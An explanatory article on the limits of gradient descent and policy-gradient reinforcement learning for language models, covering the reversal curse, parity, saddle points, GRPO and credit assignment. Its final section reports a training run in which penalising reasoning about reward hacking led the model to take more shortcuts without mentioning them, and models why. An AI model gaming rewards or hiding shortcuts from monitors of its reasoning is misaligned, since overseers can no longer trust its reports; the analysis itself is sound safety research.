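- **A hierarchy:** 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The facts came from the real world, but nonsense words replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives.

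The fine-tuned model scored near zero on the celebrity reversals, although guessing among the four names would have scored 25%. It always chose names it had learned to predict during training, but the correct name had appeared only at the start of sentences. With the dataset in its prompt, the model scored close to 100%.

Lampinen and colleagues then used the model's ability to reason in context to improve its training data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse each sentence, and to work out what each document implied when combined with the others. Fine-tuning on the original data plus these inferences raised accuracy to about the level of learning in context on the celebrity reversals, and often above it on the hierarchy. The added sentences followed from the original ones, but the loss now depended on how well the model predicted them. The researchers still had to decide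 which kinds of inference to request, and their instructions included examples of reversals.

Ordinary fine-tuning still did better than chance on reversals in the hierarchy, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts. If a model learns that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the second fact makes it more likely to say that eagles are birds. Fine-tuning also did better than chance on syllogisms, some of which a model can solve by associating words.

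Learning in context has limits too. When Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words, accuracy in context fell considerably. On some tests, including syllogisms, a smaller model, Flash-8B, did worse in context than after ordinary fine-tuning.

For other kinds of inference, varied wording can be enough. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3 models invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when cooled. They measured how often a model stated the fact relevant to a question and how often it answered the question. After training on one repeated statement, the rate of stating the fact was 26 to 28 points higher than the rate of answering the question. After training on 24 varied examples, the gap was only 3 to 4 points. Examples that only restated the fact or asked for it narrowed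 the gap almost as much, so the training data did not need to include the inferences.

### Why the inference doesn't reach the weights

A model can store a fact in a form that lets it repeat the fact but not reason with it. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on biomedical and academic facts. For example, they taught a model that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets this gene, then asked it which drug targets genes that embryos express. The models recalled at least 97% of the individual facts but correctly answered only 5–18% of two-step questions like this one.

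Dai and colleagues then copied the model's representation of the first item in the question, such as "embryo", from one layer to another while the model was answering. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%. These figures are upper limits, because they chose the layers by checking which ones produced correct answers. Copying a representation from an unrelated fact helped much less. The models had evidently stored useful information in layers where the later steps of reasoning did not use it.

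Their explanation is that once a model has memorised a sentence, its loss on that sentence is close to zero, so the gradient is too small to move the information any further. To test this, they added a term to the loss that made the middle layers' representation of the item more like a later layer's. Accuracy on two-step questions nearly doubled in two Qwen models and rose by about a fifth in two Llama models.

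Word order is a further obstacle. When a model reads "Ana's husband is Ben", it may well infer during the forward pass that Ben's wife is Ana, but only once it reaches "Ben". By then it has already predicted every word in the sentence, so the loss on that sentence does not depend on the inference.

Adding "Ben's wife is Ana" to the same document may not solve the problem. If the earlier text already leads the model to expect "Ana", the model learns little from seeing it, as with inoculation prompting. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is one reason their added inferences worked better when they split documents into single sentences.

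Training on every sentence in both directions would not work in general either. Zhu and colleagues point out that a loss that treated both directions alike could teach a model "tall is John" from "John is tall". Whether a sentence is reversible depends on its meaning, so a person or a model has to judge each one and put the result into the training data.

Psychologists use the term latent learning for picking up information that is useless now but may be useful later. Rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty ignore food and water in a maze, but go straight to them once they are hungry or thirsty. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one example of this. They acknowledge that models sometimes combine facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy. They propose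 retrieving the original text and placing it in the model's context when a question makes it relevant.

### Reasoning over stored facts at answer time

A model can also recall facts from its own weights, write them down and reason about them before it answers. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this. They fine-tuned it on new facts, then on a few examples of reasoning that recalled and combined such facts, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

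On a simplified version of the nonsense hierarchy, the model solved syllogisms about as well as it did with all the facts in its prompt. It also reasoned well about a second hierarchy that it had seen only in the first stage. Training on added inferences did not help with the second hierarchy, because those inferences were all about the first. Through gradient descent, the model had learned to use its stored facts in a way that also worked for facts it had never practised on.

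Reversals remained difficult when no other facts led to the answer. For the invented celebrities, the model learned to guess names and check each one. When asked which free-diver swam with the Kraken, it recalled and rejected an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist and many others. The method works because each check goes from name to description, the direction the model learned in training.

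The model has to generate the right name before it can check it, so Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained it to produce names from the dataset at random. It often made mistakes when checking names as well. With sixteen attempts per question, it was more likely to find the answer at least once, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low. It did much better when the facts were in its prompt.

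## How far ahead can a gradient step see?

Gradient descent is also called blind because it has no information beyond the next step. The two-weight network from the first section shows how soon its information runs out.

### One step at four learning rates

A gradient gives a first-order approximation of the loss, which treats the loss as a straight slope. If the weights w change by d, the approximation is

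L(w + d) ≈ L(w) + g·d

where g is the gradient and g·d is the sum of the products of matching entries. Gradient descent chooses d = −ηg, where η is the learning rate, so the predicted fall in the loss is η times the squared length of g. The network starts at w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 3, with a loss of 2 and a gradient of (12, 2). The squared length is 12² + 2² = 148.

| Learning rate | New weights (w1, w2) | Predicted loss | True loss |
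|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | (0.488, 2.998) | 1.852 | 1.855 |
| 0.01 | (0.38, 2.98) | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| 0.03 | (0.14, 2.94) | −2.44 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | (−0.7, 2.8) | −12.8 | 0.5 |

The last two predictions are impossible, because half a squared error can't be negative. The approximation ignores how the slope changes along the way. The direction stays useful over a longer step than the prediction does, since a rate of 0.03 takes the output almost to its target. But the gradient doesn't indicate that 0.03 is a good rate and 0.1 a bad one.

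At a learning rate of 0.1, the hidden unit's sum becomes −0.7 × 2 = −1.4, so ReLU switches the unit off. The output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Both gradients are now zero, as they are for every weight into or out of a unit that is off. More training on this example changes nothing, although many other weight settings would fit it perfectly. Checking the loss after the step would not have revealed the problem, because the loss fell from 2 to 0.5. A negative input would switch the unit back on, so a more varied dataset might allow its weights to change again.

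But more examples don't always help. *Training Under Challenge* (2026) constructs a network with two hidden units that are both off for one of n training examples. Training fits all the other examples and settles at a loss of c²/(2n), where c is the target of the example it missed. With four examples and c = 1, the loss is 0.125, although other weights would bring it to zero.

Local information can be useful even where the gradient is zero. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah studied a model that rounds its output down to one of several dozen levels. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes the rounded output, so the gradient is almost always zero and therefore useless. A different update rule, which also used only local information, solved the problem efficiently.

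### Changes that only work together

A gradient measures the effect of each weight separately, so it can fail to reflect an improvement that requires changing two weights at once. For example, suppose the loss is (1 − ab)², where a and b are weights. At a = b = 0, the loss is 1. Changing either weight alone leaves ab at 0, so the gradient is zero, even though setting both weights to 1 would reduce the loss to 0.

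Raising both weights even slightly, to 0.1, lowers the loss to 0.98, while raising one and lowering the other increases it to 1.02. A point where the gradient is zero but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others is called a saddle point.

Gradient descent can't leave this saddle if it starts exactly there, but starting nearby is enough. At a = b = 0.1, both entries of the gradient are −0.198. With a learning rate of 0.1, training goes as follows:

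| Steps | a and b | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.0006 |

Near the saddle, the weights grow by about 20% per step, so starting a hundred times closer would add only about 25 steps. This is one reason to start networks with random weights instead of zeros.

Escape becomes much slower when more weights have to change together. If the loss is (1 − w₁w₂⋯wₖ)² and every weight is 0.1, each entry of the gradient is about 2 × 0.1ᵏ⁻¹ in size, which is 0.2 for two weights, 0.002 for four and two billionths for ten.

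### A target that gives no hint of progress

Some tasks have this problem wherever training starts. In a parity task, the target depends on a secretly chosen subset of the input's bits. It is +1 if an even number of those bits are 1, and −1 if an odd number are. The network has to learn this rule from examples.

A nearly correct guess at the subset predicts no better than a random one. Suppose the secret subset is bits 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a network has learned the parity of bits 1, 2 and 3. The network is right when bit 4 is 0 and wrong when bit 4 is 1, so it is right on half of all inputs. The same is true for any other wrong subset, because any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs.

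Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on random parities. The networks were large enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the number of input bits grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

Their theorem explains why. Let H be the set of possible targets and |H| the number of them. For a target h in H, let F_h(w) be the loss at weights w, averaged over all inputs, and let ∇F_h(w) be its gradient. The theorem bounds how much this gradient varies from one target to another:

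average over h of ‖∇F_h(w) − mean gradient‖² ≤ G² / |H|

The double bars denote length, and the mean gradient is the average of ∇F_h(w) over all the targets. G² is any upper bound on the squared length of the gradient of the network's output, averaged over inputs. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The targets are uncorrelated, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero over the inputs, and the square of each averages at most 1.
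- The network's output is differentiable with respect to its weights.
- The loss is half the squared error, or a classification loss that changes no faster than the output does, with targets of +1 and −1.

For half the squared error, the gradient is the average of (output − target) × (gradient of the output), so the target affects it only through its correlation with the output's gradient. By a version of Pythagoras' theorem, the squares of these correlations, summed over all the uncorrelated targets, are at most G², so their average over the |H| targets is at most G²/|H|.

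Thirty bits have 2³⁰ subsets, or about 1.07 billion. The choice of target typically changes the gradient by at most G/32,768, the square root of the bound. A batch of B examples estimates the gradient with random noise of roughly G/√B, so the noise falls to the size of that change only when B reaches about a billion, which is roughly the number of possible inputs.

The bound holds for any architecture, although G depends on the network. It applies to a target chosen at random, so it does not rule out learning a particular parity that the designers know in advance. It also covers only the gradient at one setting of the weights. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) gives a result about whole training runs, which *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) restates. If the gradients contain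 tiny worst-case errors, then after a number of steps polynomial in the number of bits, the network is about as inaccurate as one that always outputs 0.

None of this proves that stochastic gradient descent can never learn parity. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm could reconstruct the parity from the gradients on individual random inputs, and conjectures that gradient descent could learn it from a carefully chosen starting point. Each label gives one equation about which bits are in the subset, so a little over 30 examples are usually enough to solve for 30 unknowns. Averaging the examples' gradients removes nearly all of this information.

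### Targets that networks can learn in stages

Gradient descent does much better when part of the target is easy to learn and makes the next part easier. Compare two targets that depend on four unknown bits out of d, with each bit written as +1 or −1:

- z₁z₂z₃z₄, which is a parity of four bits
- z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄, which is called a staircase

The staircase is far easier to learn, although it looks more complicated. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, explain this by the strength of the signal at a random start. For a product of k bits, the part of the gradient that points to the right bits is about d^(−(k−1)/2) in size. With d = 100, that is about 1 for the single bit z₁ and about 1/1,000 for the product of four, so the network learns z₁ first. Once it responds to z₁, the term z₁z₂ gives a strong signal about z₂, and the network learns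 the remaining bits in the same way.

Abbe and colleagues measure this difficulty by a target's leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible.

| Target | New bits in each term | Leap | Approximate training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | d |
| z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₂z₃z₄z₅z₆z₇ | 1, 2, 4 | 4 | d³ |
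| z₁z₂z₃z₄ | 4 | 4 | d³ |

With 100 bits, the difference is between about a hundred steps and about a million, ignoring constants and logarithms. In one of the paper's experiments, the target had terms with 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each including all the bits of the one before. The loss stayed almost flat for long periods and dropped each time the network learned another term. During each flat period the network is slowly escaping a saddle point, and larger leaps make these periods longer.

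The general rule is a conjecture, but Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for inputs drawn from a bell curve and networks with one hidden layer, trained one layer at a time on a restricted class of targets. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) shows that the sum of two ReLU units has a leap of 2. The network first learns the direction midway between the two units, and later the direction that separates them. *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) describes "deep staircases", in which the network learns the visible features first, and information passed backward through the layers then reveals others that forward-only learning would miss.

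How much of real networks' success this explains depends on whether real tasks resemble staircases. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) suggests one reason they might: physical processes often build large structures from local interactions at smaller scales.

### Supplying the missing steps

If a target has no easy parts, engineers can add some. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues gave a network k small images, each showing a line that slopes up or down. The network had to work out whether the number of downward lines was odd or even. When they trained it on the final answer alone, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line during training, it learned quickly with three or more images.

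Huang and colleagues did something similar with a parity of 16 bits out of 30. They split the problem into a tree in which the first level multiplies pairs of secret bits, the next multiplies pairs of those products, and so on until a single product, the answer, remains. At first, the training data included the correct value at every point in the tree. They then removed these values in stages until the model, a four-layer transformer, had to produce the answer from the 30 bits alone. It reached 100% accuracy.

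The theorem on parity shows how much the extra labels can help. There are about 145 million ways to choose 16 bits from 30, so without intermediate values the target changes the gradient by at most about G/12,000. There are only 435 ways to choose a pair, so for a product in the first level the bound is G/21. The final model needs no intermediate values, so a single forward pass could represent the solution all along, and the difficulty was in finding it. However, the researchers built the shape of the tree into a simplified transformer, so the model only had to learn which bits belonged where.

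Breaking the problem down the same way in every example also helps. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) trained transformers on parities of up to 90 bits out of 100, with written intermediate steps. The number of examples needed hardly depended on the number of bits in the parity when the steps always came in the same order, but grew almost in proportion to it when the order varied from example to example.

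Changing the inputs can work too. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations* (2026), a network learned a parity of five bits when each input was a slightly altered version of the previous one. If only one bit flips and the label flips too, that bit must be one of the five.

A network trained without intermediate steps may fail because it cannot compute the answer, rather than because gradient descent cannot find a solution. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Ceiling of a Task* that no transformer of fixed depth can, in one pass, combine a long enough sequence of rearrangements of five objects into a single rearrangement, however it is trained. The transformer then needs to write out the running result to compute the answer, as well as to learn how to compute it.

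### Do large networks find a way round?

A common reply to the claim that gradient descent is short-sighted is that large networks rarely get stuck. A point with zero gradient is a trap only if the loss curves upward in every direction, and a large network has many directions. If each of 100 curvatures were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the rest, all of them would be positive about once in 10³⁰ cases. Real curvatures are not independent, so this is only an illustration. Extra units help in the same way, because when one ReLU unit switches off, thousands of others can still reduce the error.

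This is a good reply to the two-weight examples, but not to parity. The networks that failed at 30 bits had 300 hidden units, far more than they needed to represent the answer. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues attribute such failures to uninformative gradients, not to saddle points or poor local minima, so an escape direction helps only if the gradient gives a usable signal along it.

### How finite steps respond to curvature

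Another reply is that real training steps are not infinitely small, so their effect depends on more than the slope. The simplest case is a loss of ½Sx², where S is the curvature. A step with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηS). If S is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so each step moves x to the other side of the minimum and farther from it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the threshold is 200.

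In real networks, the largest curvature of the loss, called the sharpness, tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η, where η is the learning rate. It then hovers around that value, and the loss keeps falling over the long run, with temporary rises, even though training should break down at this point according to the simple theory. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) explain how training recovers in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*. Bouncing across the valley automatically pushes the weights towards places where the valley is wider. For example, if the loss is ½sx² and s is now a weight too, the gradient for s is ½x². This is positive on both sides of the valley, so every bounce lowers s. With a learning rate of 0.1, the threshold is 20.

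| Steps | x | s | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| 5 | −1.52 | 20.6 | 23.9 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 19.9 | 33.1 |
| 15 | −1.48 | 19.2 | 21.1 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 18.8 | 7.0 |

The bounces grow until s drops below 20, then shrink. The loss more than triples before it falls below its starting value, and the update rule uses only gradients.

Cohen and colleagues averaged out such oscillations to get a smooth path, which they call the central flow. The loss falls steadily along this path, and its equations accurately predicted long stretches of training for several kinds of network. They derived the equations informally and only for training that uses the whole dataset at every step. The equations do not explain why sharpness rises, and *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) notes that earlier accounts also took this rise for granted.

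So a sequence of steps can respond to features of the loss that no single gradient describes. Cohen and colleagues find that some optimizers move towards regions where they can take larger steps. The bouncing already under way causes this movement, though it resembles planning. In the example, if x were exactly 0, s would get no gradient, however sharp the valley was.

### Later training and deployment

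Curvature can make a model harder to train later. Engineers usually lower the learning rate, η, towards the end of pretraining, which raises the threshold of 2/η and allows the sharpness to rise. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) found that a related measure of sharpness kept rising through most of the training of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights. A sharper model is more easily damaged by the weight changes that fine-tuning makes.

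This can cancel out the benefit of more pretraining. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of a 1-billion-weight model pretrained on 2.3 trillion and 3 trillion tokens. The 3-trillion-token version was better before fine-tuning. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, it was about 2% worse on several standard tests, and no better than a version pretrained on half as many tokens. They did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-weight model pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

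Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the problem to the falling learning rate. In one 3-billion-weight model, the damage from fine-tuning jumped just when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. They acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The falling learning rate may not fully explain the problem, because Springer and colleagues also trained small models whose learning rates all fell to zero, and those with longer pretraining were still more fragile. On either account, pretraining lowered its own loss while making the model easier to damage by fine-tuning. That loss did not include the later fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had no effect on the gradient.

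Kalra and colleagues computed fine-tuning steps for OLMo-2 and measured how large a step could be before it raised the loss on other data. When the fine-tuning data was mostly mathematics, the limit for ordinary pretraining text was about a tenth of the limit for other tasks. Mixing in pretraining text raised that limit, and a mix with about 70% pretraining text allowed the largest steps without harming any of the tasks they measured.

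The best mixture depends on how people will use the model. In the same experiments, large steps on mostly mathematical data gave the best scores on school mathematics but lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge. Engineers can anticipate which skill will matter after deployment and choose the data accordingly. Gradient descent then follows the loss on that mixture, and a use they did not anticipate does not influence the update.

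## What does the gradient see when the reward comes from outside the network?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on rewards for its own answers, often from a checking program that backpropagation can't pass through. A policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the probability of the answer instead. ("Policy" is the field's word for a model's way of choosing what to do.)

### From a reward to a gradient

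Suppose a model gives each possible answer y to a question the probability p(y), and that answer earns the reward R(y). The average reward is

J = Σ p(y) × R(y)

summed over all possible answers. If one weight w changes slightly, the rewards stay the same, because each depends only on the answer. Only the probabilities change, so

∂J/∂w = Σ R(y) × ∂p(y)/∂w

There are far too many possible answers to add up. But the derivative of log p(y) is ∂p(y)/∂w divided by p(y), so the same quantity is

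∂J/∂w = Σ p(y) × R(y) × ∂log p(y)/∂w

This is an average over answers drawn from the model itself. To estimate it, a computer samples a few answers, multiplies each reward by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, and averages the results. This estimator, called REINFORCE, comes from a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, who had also worked on the 1986 backpropagation paper. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives current methods from it.

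The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and backpropagation computes the gradient of each term through every layer. Training on a sampled answer with a reward of 1 is therefore the same calculation as fine-tuning on that answer, and any other reward multiplies the gradient by its value.

Two models that give the same answer with the same probability can therefore get different updates, as networks A and B did earlier, because the gradient depends on how each one computed the answer. The reason for the reward does not affect the update. If a bug in the checking program gives "yes" a reward of 1 on every question, a model that wrongly answers "yes" gets the same update as it would if "yes" were right.

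### Four answers to one question

Subtracting the same number from every reward for a question doesn't change the average policy gradient, because the probabilities must always add up to 1. It does make the estimate less noisy if the number is close to the average reward. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples a group of answers and subtracts the group's mean. The usual version, which *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) sets out, also divides by the group's standard deviation:

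advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

For example, a model answers "What is 17 × 24?" four times, and a program checks only the number the model submits each time. In the second answer, the model explains its mistake after submitting.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Submits 408 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Writes 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 58, submits 398, then adds that 17 × 4 should have been 68 | 0 | −0.58 |
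| Submits 418 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Submits 308 | 0 | −0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.43, each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.43, and the advantages add up to zero.

Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, but the push on a token's logit is the advantage times (1 − the token's probability), so less probable tokens get a larger push. In the second answer, a token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of −0.29, and one with 0.99 gets about −0.006. But if the model gave a probability of 0.5 to both the "58" that caused the mistake and the "68" that corrects it, the update pushes both down equally. Mishra and colleagues describe this as GRPO giving credit between answers but not within an answer.

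If all four answers are wrong, the mean reward is 0 and so is every advantage. The reward then contributes nothing to the gradient, even if the model could explain exactly what went wrong each time. This is common on hard questions, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time will get all four answers wrong about 96% of the time. The advantages are also 0 when all four answers are right, because every reward equals the mean.

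In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted such groups while training models on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. With eight attempts at each task, 59–64% of the groups were all successes or all failures. In the run with their own method, all-failure groups fell from 46% to 6% during training, while all-success groups rose from 12% to 70%.

Even a mixed group supplies little information from outside. Four right-or-wrong rewards have only 16 possible outcomes, so they carry at most 4 bits. Everything else in an update to billions of weights comes from the question, the sampled words and the network's own computations. Extra answers may also add less than their number suggests. When Mishra and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model on school mathematics, the answers' gradient contributions varied in only about two independent directions, whether there were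 two answers or eight.

### When a diagnosis pays

A single update makes the second answer's explanation less likely, but this effect averages out over many samples. Once the model has submitted 398, its reward is 0 whatever it writes next. Suppose it explains the mistake half the time and stops the other half. When it explains, the update lowers the logit of the explanation's first token by 0.29. When it stops, the update makes stopping less likely, which raises that token's logit by 0.29. Both cases are equally common, so the changes cancel on average.

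The same reasoning works for any choice between two options. If the model picks the first with probability q, the average push towards it, before dividing by the standard deviation, is

q × (1 − q) × (average reward with it − average reward without it)

The difference in brackets is zero for an explanation that comes after the answer, but it can be positive for a check before submitting. If checking raises the chance of success from 25% to 40%, and the model checks 10% of the time, the push is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.0135. This is small, but it keeps pointing the same way until the model checks almost every time. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to look for its own mistakes this way, as it did with the Countdown model that learned to check its solutions in writing.

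The formula has no term for whether the diagnosis is true, so a false explanation that happens to prompt a successful second attempt earns the same reward as a true one.

GRPO departs slightly from this average because it usually divides each answer's contribution by the answer's length, so it lowers the probability of each token less when a wrong answer is longer. This slightly favours longer wrong answers, whether the extra text is a correct diagnosis or padding.

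### Where the gradient stops

A language model picks each word at random, using the probabilities it computes. Suppose it gives "left" a probability of 0.6 and "right" 0.4. The computer draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "left" if the number is below 0.6. If the draw is 0.37, a weight change that raises 0.6 to 0.601 doesn't change the choice. The slope of the choice with respect to the probability is therefore zero, as it was for the rounded outputs in the previous section, and the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all earlier steps by that zero. A policy gradient avoids this by treating the sampled words as fixed and differentiating only their probabilities.

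As a result, the gradient from one answer carries no information about what the model would have written later if it had chosen a different word earlier. That information comes only from comparing answers in which the model happened to choose differently.

The break affects only the choice of word, not the activations. When the model writes "68" in its explanation, it uses activations from the positions where it read the question and its own earlier "58", and backpropagation runs through all of them.

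Gradients also can't pass through tool calls. When a model uses a search engine, its query is sampled text, the search engine isn't differentiable, and the results come back as more input. Zhu and colleagues compute their loss only on tokens the model generated and place the feedback in the model's context. Training can change how the model processes the results and how likely it is to send that query again, but the gradient contains no information about how a slightly different query would have changed the results.

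Two separate conversations share weights but no activations, so backpropagation can't carry an error signal from one to the other. A policy gradient can still use a reward that depends on both, by multiplying each conversation's log-probability gradient by that reward. But both conversations get the same reward, even if only one contained a mistake.

### Value estimates and step-by-step rewards

Credit assignment means working out which parts of an answer deserve the reward or the blame. One approach is to estimate a value at each point in the answer, which is the average reward the model can expect if it continues from there. The credit for a step is the change in value. PPO, which is older than GRPO, trains a second network to estimate values, and Mishra and colleagues say this doubles the memory and computation.

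The invented values below show how this might work for the second answer. The last column is GRPO's advantage before it is divided by the standard deviation.

| Part of the answer | Value afterwards | Credit from values | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Question only) | 0.25 | | |
| 17 × 20 = 340 | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| 17 × 4 = 58 | 0.05 | −0.35 | −0.25 |
| Submits 398 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Explains the mistake | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

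The credits from values add up to −0.25, which is the reward minus the starting value. The faulty step gets the most blame, the correct step before it gets credit, and the explanation gets neither. Values can also provide a signal when every answer in a group fails, as long as the starting value is above zero. But values only show where the chance of success dropped, so a drop of 0.35 looks the same whether the cause was bad arithmetic or a misread question.

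All this depends on accurate estimates. Engineers can restart the model several times from the same point and count how often it succeeds, instead of training a second network, but this requires many extra answers. *Know When to Stop* (2026) lists several methods of this kind.

Another approach is to grade the steps directly. *Know When to Stop* uses a process reward model, a network that grades individual steps, to find the first wrong step in a failed answer. Training then rewards everything before that step and penalises everything from there on. This would also penalise a correct explanation of the mistake, because the explanation would come after the first wrong step. *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026) applies step-by-step grading to medical reasoning, with exponentially heavier penalties for earlier mistakes.

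With step-by-step rewards, a judgement about what went wrong does affect the update, because engineers have turned the judgement into numbers. A wrong judgement changes the weights just as effectively as a right one. Zhu and colleagues warn that learned step rewards also invite reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly.

### Does the credit reach the faulty step?

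*From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, lists more than a dozen recent methods. Higher task scores don't show that a method assigns credit or blame to the right steps, so Zhu and colleagues measured the accuracy of those assignments separately.

They took 300 failed attempts at ALFWorld tasks and had another language model mark the decisive mistake in each, meaning the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. For each method, they ranked the steps in each attempt by how heavily the method had penalised them. A method scored 1 if the marked step came first in its ranking, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, with a tolerance of one step.

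| Method | Average score | Most penalised step was exactly the marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.266 | |
| GiGPO | 0.303 | 21 of 300 |
| FAULT | 0.494 | 82 of 300 |

GRPO stayed close to random because it gives every step the same penalty. GiGPO, a variant, also compares attempts that passed through the same situation, such as the same point in a kitchen search. It penalises a failed attempt at every situation that a successful attempt also reached, and its heaviest penalty usually fell several steps after the decisive mistake.

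Zhu and colleagues propose FAULT, a method in which the model lists its mistakes after each attempt, once it knows whether it succeeded. The model first learns to do this from examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model. Each entry must give the type of mistake, the step, and an exact quotation from that step, and a program discards entries whose quotation doesn't match. A regression on recent attempts then estimates how strongly each type of mistake is associated with failure, and this estimate determines how much to penalise the listed steps. The text of the list gets no policy gradient, because the model could otherwise learn to avoid penalties by reporting fewer mistakes.

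Zhu and colleagues trained a 4-billion-weight model with each method from the same starting point. The model trained with FAULT succeeded on 91.0% of new ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO and 71.6% for GRPO. On questions that needed at most four steps of searching, FAULT scored 43.8%, slightly below GiGPO at 46.5% and GRPO at 45.7%. This fits the idea that locating a mistake matters more in long tasks, since ALFWorld attempts can run to 30 steps.

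A language model chose which step to mark as decisive, so FAULT's higher score may partly reflect two language models reading a transcript in similar ways. Nobody reran the attempts with the marked step corrected. Even by this standard, FAULT's heaviest penalty landed exactly on the marked step in only 27% of the attempts.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A policy gradient makes whatever earns a penalty less likely, whether or not the designers meant to discourage it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied to its written reasoning.

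Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Frequency of words about hacking in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the penalty by reading the model's reasoning would have thought it was working. If the features in the second row are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4/11.2 ≈ 4.1), while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth (1.26 × 63.6/88.8 ≈ 0.90). Most of the 61% drop would then come from the model using fewer telltale words, not from it taking or discussing far fewer shortcuts.

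This was a small training run, not part of any production model. Google also looked at a comparable run after removing the reasoning from view. The frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning caused the drop.

The formula for a choice between two options shows how such a penalty can backfire. Suppose a shortcut earns a reward of 1, an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average, and mentioning a shortcut costs 0.4. Given that the model takes a shortcut, mentioning it always lowers the reward, so mentions become rarer. If the model mentions a share m of its shortcuts, the advantage of taking one over making an honest attempt is

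1 − 0.4m − 0.5 = 0.5 − 0.4m

At the start of Google's run, m was about 0.89. At that value, a shortcut is still worth 0.14 more than an honest attempt, so shortcuts become more common from the start, and they earn more reward as mentions disappear.

A harsher penalty would only delay this. If the penalty for a mention is 0.8, taking a shortcut at first earns 0.21 less than not taking one. But mentions still become rarer, and once m drops below 0.625, taking a shortcut earns more again. The model doesn't need to intend to hide anything, because unmentioned shortcuts earn more reward than mentioned ones.

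Real training combines many such incentives, and their effects are hard to separate by inspection. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

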